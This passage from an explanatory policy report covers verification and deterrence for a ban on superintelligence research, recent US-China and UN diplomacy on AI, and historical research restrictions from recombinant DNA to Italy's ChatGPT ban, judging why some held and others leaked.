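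Forbidden research by existing AI models would be harder to detect than the training of new ones, and Scher considers it much harder. From outside the building, an AI agent designing training methods looks much like one answering customers' questions, because both involve running an existing model. Inspectors would have to read what the agents were working on, which is the information companies and armies least want to share. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks even with the company's cooperation, and a rival government would have to study a laboratory that might be trying to mislead it.

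A waiting period is the easiest version to verify, because inspectors could record when training ended and watch how the company used the finished model. They would still need to know about every model, including any at a secret site.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, propose a system of deterrence that needs no treaty. They argue that a country close to dominating the world through AI would threaten its rivals' survival, so the rivals would sabotage its project. The sabotage might escalate from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to the bombing of data centres. If every country expected this, none would try to dominate the others through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine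 of mutual assured destruction. They want governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to build data centres far from cities.

Unlike a treaty, this kind of deterrence could restrain a government that would never admit inspectors. But a country has to know when to act. Under nuclear deterrence, it retaliates after an attack that no one could miss. To stop a superintelligence, it would have to strike beforehand, based on a guess about what was happening inside a rival's computers. It might act after the rival had already succeeded, or act too early and start a war over an ordinary product. Recursive self-improvement makes the timing harder to judge because the decisive progress might come from better methods, with no new data centre visible to satellites.

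MIRI's draft treaty also allows sabotage, but as a means of enforcing agreed limits. A forbidden training run gives countries a clearer reason to act than a general fear that a rival is getting too far ahead. Deterrence might therefore work better alongside a treaty than in place of one.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and China have agreed to talk, but not to limit anything. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would launch a dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". This is a natural place to start because neither government gives up anything by keeping models from terrorists. In 2024, Xi had agreed with President Joe Biden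 that people must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general), which would next meet by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both and said it respected the American wording. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

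As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the November meeting took place. Even a working channel would be only an early step, because the sequence Scher suggests for reaching a full treaty puts secure communication and information exchange well before any limit on training.

Trump rejected a limit on the day the summit's results came out. He said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and that its lead over China was a year or more, according to CBS News. Most published estimates are shorter. A president who believes the lead is long and secure has little reason to trade it for a treaty. If he expected it to disappear, he might prefer to negotiate while the United States still had something to offer.

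The United Nations has moved more slowly. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to publish yearly assessments of AI. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel deals only with non-military AI and cannot prescribe policy. Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. The panel could still help governments agree on how dangerous AI is, which any treaty with a danger threshold would require. But it has no inspectors and no right to enter data centres, and member states would have to negotiate a separate agreement to provide either.

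## What earlier restrictions on research did

No government has yet halted frontier AI research, so evidence on whether a ban would move the work elsewhere has to come from other fields. Since the late 1960s, scientists and officials have restricted several kinds of research and technology. Some restrictions held for decades, but programmers got around one within a week.

### Recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could splice genes from one species into another, making recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria carrying tumour genes or resistance to antibiotics would infect laboratory workers and spread. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop the riskiest experiments until a conference could assess them. Time's *Doomsday* describes a short list of these experiments, covering work with animal tumour viruses and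 work that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, in California, and most participants agreed to resume work under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued guidelines in mid-1976 that set a level of containment for each type of experiment, up to airlocks and compulsory showers. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested against the halt but all of them observed it. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for a presidential bioethics commission, also found no known violation.

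The halt was an easy test because it lasted about seven months and covered few experiments. The guidelines were a harder test because several teams were racing to clone medically valuable genes. Cook-Deegan counts two violations. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier molecule that the NIH had provisionally approved but not yet certified. Ullrich had misunderstood the rules at first. In March he destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier, which turned out to be less safe than the uncertified one. The public didn't learn of the violation until a reporter broke the story in September.

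The other violation was deliberate. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. His university had been considering a similar treatment for 14 months, and rejected it the day after he finished. The American rules still applied to him abroad, because they covered American researchers wherever they worked. Rumours among blood specialists exposed him within three months, and he resigned as head of his department and lost several grants.

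Another team moved abroad without breaking any rule. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard biologist, wanted to make human insulin in bacteria, which required much stricter containment than the rat gene. In the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, he recalls taking a group of students and researchers to Porton Down, Britain's germ warfare laboratory, and working there for a month without success. *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (Chira, 1978) reported that a contaminated tube had ruined the experiments. In this case the work moved to a more secure laboratory. Meanwhile, the new company Genentech and its partners built the human gene from chemicals, a method the guidelines treated more leniently, and made human insulin in 1978.

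Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, writes that Asilomar succeeded because the scientists doing the work raised the alarm themselves and acted before an entrenched opposition could form. He doubted that the same method would work where people had strong financial interests or deep moral disagreements. Scientists also had selfish reasons to comply. The NIH could withhold their grants, and over several years Congress considered 16 bills that might have imposed stricter rules, though none became law.

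The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, as experiments showed the risks were small. Katja Grace, who studied the episode for MIRI, concluded that the dangers had been effectively nonexistent. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that competing scientists can pause their work together for a few months, but weak evidence that they would have continued the pause for years if the danger had proved real. Cook-Deegan thinks more of them would have broken the guidelines if the rules had been more burdensome or less flexible.

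### Embryonic stem cells and fertility research

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Embryonic stem cells can grow into any type of cell in the body, but scientists obtained them by destroying embryos. States, companies and donors could still fund research on any cell line. President Barack Obama lifted the limit in March 2009.

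Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An international gap in human ES cell research*, found 132 papers published by the end of 2004 that had used human embryonic stem cells. They compared the journals of 108 papers from 2002 to 2004. American teams wrote 32 of these, foreign teams 53 and mixed teams 23. The American papers appeared in more influential journals on average, and new American institutions were entering the field at about the same rate as foreign ones. Only 19 of the 132 papers used or created cell lines that the policy excluded. Most foreign teams used the approved lines even though they could use any line, so the exclusion of new lines probably explains only part of the gap in output.

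Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated what American scientists would have produced without the policy. They counted the later papers that cited 16 founding papers on stem cells, and those that cited 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that scientists discovered at about the same time and that no policy restricted. If American work fell behind foreign work on stem cells but not on RNA interference, they attributed the difference to the policy and the uncertainty around it. By this measure, American stem cell output was 59% below the expected level in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below it from 2004 to 2007. When they looked at 2007 alone, they could not detect a gap.

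Researchers at the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely, partly because they could raise private money. Harvard's stem cell institute had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. Other American institutions recovered only in part. Papers by American teams working alone fell the most, while Americans' papers with foreign partners held up after 2001. Many scientists got round the limit by finding a new funder or a foreign partner, without emigrating.

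How much the policy contributed to the decline is disputed. Furman and colleagues accept that uncertainty may have discouraged research more than the policy itself did. In 2001, output was already 51% below the expected level, although Bush announced the policy only that August and papers usually take six months to a year to appear. When Furman and colleagues used other stem cell research as the comparison, they found a significant decline only in 2002 and 2003, though scientists could easily switch between the two fields.

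The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argues the opposite, that the policy increased total funding by prompting states, companies and donors to contribute. But Furman and colleagues found that little state money had arrived when the recovery began. The recovery may not have lasted, either. *The race is on* found that American publication slowed relative to other countries between 2008 and 2010, just as the limit was ending. By then scientists also had a substitute, since they had learned in 2007 to make similar stem cells from ordinary adult human cells instead of embryos.

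An older funding limit had a worse side effect, because it moved research to people in the same country who were under less supervision. From 1980 to 1993 the US government could not fund research on in vitro fertilisation, because its rules required approval from a review board that no longer existed. Private clinics carried on with the research. According to Cook-Deegan, a congressional agency concluded in 1988 that the government had thereby lost its most direct means of preventing unacceptable practices.

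### Experiments that make viruses more dangerous

In 2012 two teams reported that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers responded by voluntarily halting their work for about a year, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. Accidents at government laboratories then led to an official pause. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* announced on 17 October 2014 that the government would stop new funding for some of this work.

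The US funding pause on gain-of-function research covered experiments that, in the words of the health department (HHS), "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It had no deadline and was to last until the government adopted a new policy. It ended after three years and two months, when NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) replaced it with case-by-case review. A pause without a deadline can therefore end, at least when few people depend on it. HHS reported that NIH had initially identified only 18 projects that might be affected. That is too few for useful statistics on whether the pause displaced research, and it remains unclear whether any of the work moved abroad.

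A dispute over research in Wuhan, China, concerns what the pause covered. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, from a campaign group, reports that an NIH committee judged that experiments with hybrid coronaviruses fell outside the definition. Some of those viruses later made mice with human genes sicker. Critics say that the NIH funded what the government had promised to pause, while officials testified that the work never met the definition. (How Covid-19 began is a separate question, and also unresolved.)

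The same problem returned when an executive order in 2025 called for a new pause on "dangerous" experiments. According to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, staff used their own judgement to shorten the list of projects, and a senior official then ordered them to submit the full list. Officials applying the Sanders–Casar bill would face similar arguments over which AI systems "could lead to" superintelligence.

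### Encryption exports

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the United States regulated exports of strong encryption under the same law as weapons exports. The Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* explains that the controls covered products with keys longer than 40 bits. The Commerce Department then took over and allowed exports of products with keys up to 56 bits if the maker had a plan to add features for recovering the keys.

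A 40-bit key gave little protection. In 1998 campaigners built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the same machine could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. Foreign customers who wanted real security had good reason to buy from suppliers outside the United States. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey with industry sponsors, found that they could choose from 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries.

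The survey does not prove that the controls created those competitors. Hoffman and colleagues also pointed to the rapid growth of the internet, which would have increased demand for encryption under any rules. But the survey made the controls harder to defend, and George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* says it arguably led to changes in them. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* describes how the government simplified exports in January 2000 but kept the power to review sales to foreign governments and armed forces.

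The controls left a security problem behind. In 2015 researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted the weak encryption keys once meant for export, which let attackers break into supposedly secure connections.

### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, a decision Bill Joy later cited as a model for giving up dangerous technology. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons. More than 180 countries have joined it. The treaty has no inspectors, and an attempt to add them collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft agreement.

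The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian medicines business and employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments began to learn the scale of the programme after the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

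Opponents of restricting AI can fairly cite this case, since a cautious country stopped and a careless rival went ahead. But it is uncertain whether American restraint made the Soviet programme larger. The programme was decades old by 1969, and advances in genetics gave Soviet leaders a reason to expand it whatever the United States did. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, has said that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were also cheating. If so, American restraint did little to influence them.

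Most other members seem to have complied, though no one knows how many would have built such weapons without the treaty. The United States gave up little military power, because it still had nuclear weapons. Part of Fort Detrick, the centre of its old programme, became a cancer research laboratory.

### Human cloning and mirror bacteria

Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Within two weeks President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for cloning people and asked private laboratories to hold off too. Congress never passed a ban, but dozens of countries and several American states did. Nearly 30 years later, no one has confirmed the birth of a cloned baby. The company Clonaid claimed one in December 2002 but never produced evidence.

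The restraint on human cloning has lasted even though cloning technology has improved. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, but by 2018 Chinese scientists had cloned monkeys. But the prohibition has faced little pressure. Cook-Deegan found it difficult to imagine a compelling reason to clone a person, and suggested that a moratorium might mainly have to stop "an egocentric billionaire".

Cook-Deegan also described how a ban can outlaw something its drafters never considered. Several countries had banned inherited changes to human DNA, with gene splicing in mind. In 1995 researchers proposed to prevent some inherited diseases by moving the nucleus of a mother's egg into a donor's egg, which would give the child healthy mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy). A girl born this way would pass those mitochondria on to her own children, so the treatment was very likely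 a crime under German law. An American review committee, by contrast, could have changed its policy without new legislation. Britain legalised a related treatment in 2015, and doctors there have since reported eight births. A permanent ban on precursor traits could similarly outlaw useful AI that no one has yet thought of.

Scientists are now trying to stop a technology before it exists. In December 2024, 38 of them warned in the journal Science against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. Immune systems might not recognise them, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might not be able to infect them, so they could spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists thought making one would take at least a decade. They asked researchers not to try and funders not to pay for it, unless new evidence showed that mirror bacteria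 would be safe. Some of the scientists had worked towards mirror cells themselves.

The restraint on making mirror-image bacteria resembles the case for banning superintelligence more than any other example here, because the feared harm is global and no one could test it safely. But researchers give up little by complying. They can still make individual mirror-image molecules, which could be useful as drugs, and no company's value depends on making a whole bacterium. It is too early to say whether the restraint will last.

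### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard remained available, and that the authority lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the public work of about 1,800 Italian programmers with that of about 6,400 in France and Austria after Italy blocked ChatGPT. Among Italian programmers who belonged to an organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days, from a normal 2.4%. The effect was gone over the next three working days they studied. Italians had meanwhile found ways round the block. On the first working day, their Google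 searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. Use of hard-to-block connections to Tor, an anonymity network, was about 9% higher that week.

The evidence of lost output is fragile. Software releases are rare, the other three measures of output showed no significant change, and no measure changed significantly for programmers outside organisations. The evidence of evasion is stronger, because searches and Tor use rose together. This evidence of evasion is relevant to bans that stop people in one country from using a model that still runs elsewhere, but it has little relevance to a ban on training, because a virtual private network can't conceal a data centre.

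### Why some restrictions held

Five conditions seem to separate the restrictions that held from those that leaked. The ratings below are judgements. There are too few cases to tell how much each condition matters, especially since the conditions tend to occur together. For example, work worth little money also has fewer defenders.

| Restriction | Agreement among researchers | Value of the work | Visibility of violations | Capable actors | Substitute | Result |
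|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA halt | Fairly high | Low at first | Medium | Dozens of laboratories | Other experiments | Held |
| Stem cell funding limit | Low | Medium | High | Many laboratories | Private money, foreign partners | Slowed work for some years |
| Virus funding pause | Divided | Low | Medium | Few laboratories | Safer experiments | Funding stopped; displacement unclear |
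| Encryption export controls | Low | High | Low | Many companies | Foreign products | Leaked |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Not decisive | High for armed forces | Low | Several states | Nuclear weapons | Mostly held; one huge violation |
| Human cloning bans | High | Low | High after a birth | Few clinics | Other fertility treatment | Held |
| Mirror bacteria | High | Low | Medium | None yet | Mirror-image molecules | Too early to judge |
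| Italy's ChatGPT ban | Low | High | Low | Millions of users | Rival chatbots | Leaked within days |
| Frontier AI | Divided | Extremely high | High for large training runs, low for other research | A few companies | Existing models, narrow AI | No ban yet |

Commercial value is the factor most likely to undermine restrictions on frontier AI. The race to clone insulin strained the recombinant DNA guidelines within a year, even though the biotechnology industry barely existed. Investors and governments have far more at stake in AI today, and none of the restrictions that clearly held faced comparable pressure.

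AI researchers support restrictions more than experts on stem cells or encryption did, most of whom opposed the limits. The July letter from employees of frontier developers showed wide concern but did not ask for a ban, and many researchers still think the danger is exaggerated. AI researchers have not reached an agreement like that of 1974, when the scientists best able to do certain recombinant DNA experiments led the call to stop them.

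The small number of frontier developers counts in favour of a ban. Anyone with a computer could copy encryption software, but training the largest models takes huge data centres, at least until developers learn to do it with less compute. The Soviet programme also shows that known violations can understate how badly a treaty is being broken. It employed tens of thousands of people, yet for more than 15 years the treaty's record looked much better than it was.

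Substitutes can strengthen a restriction or defeat it. Stem cells from adult tissue gave scientists a lawful way to do much of the same research, while foreign encryption gave customers what the United States was trying to withhold. If a ban on superintelligence left today's models and narrow AI on sale, most customers would have a lawful substitute, but a company or government that wanted superintelligence for power over its rivals would not.

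### Where the comparison with AI fails

Most of these restrictions could be broken a few times without widespread harm. Cline's experiments endangered two patients, and one cloned baby would not have harmed the rest of humanity. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, a single successful violation could kill everyone, so a ban obeyed as widely as the recombinant DNA guidelines might still fail. If the danger is smaller, an imperfect ban could still be worthwhile.

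The recombinant DNA halt also ended easily because scientists could test the danger by starting with weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories. Their results gave the NIH grounds to relax its rules. AI researchers can study weaker models, but they do not know whether the results would apply to a superintelligence. A ban might therefore continue for decades without evidence that settled whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

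American officials could restrict much of the research on recombinant DNA, embryonic stem cells and human cloning by withholding grants. Private investors pay for frontier AI, so a similar funding limit would barely affect it. Congress would have to ban the work itself, which it never did in any of those three fields.

Finally, the earlier restrictions depended on people who could refuse to take part, gossip about a colleague or defect. Cline needed collaborators, and the Soviet programme needed thousands of scientists, one of whom eventually exposed it. A developer that automated its research could break a ban with fewer people involved.
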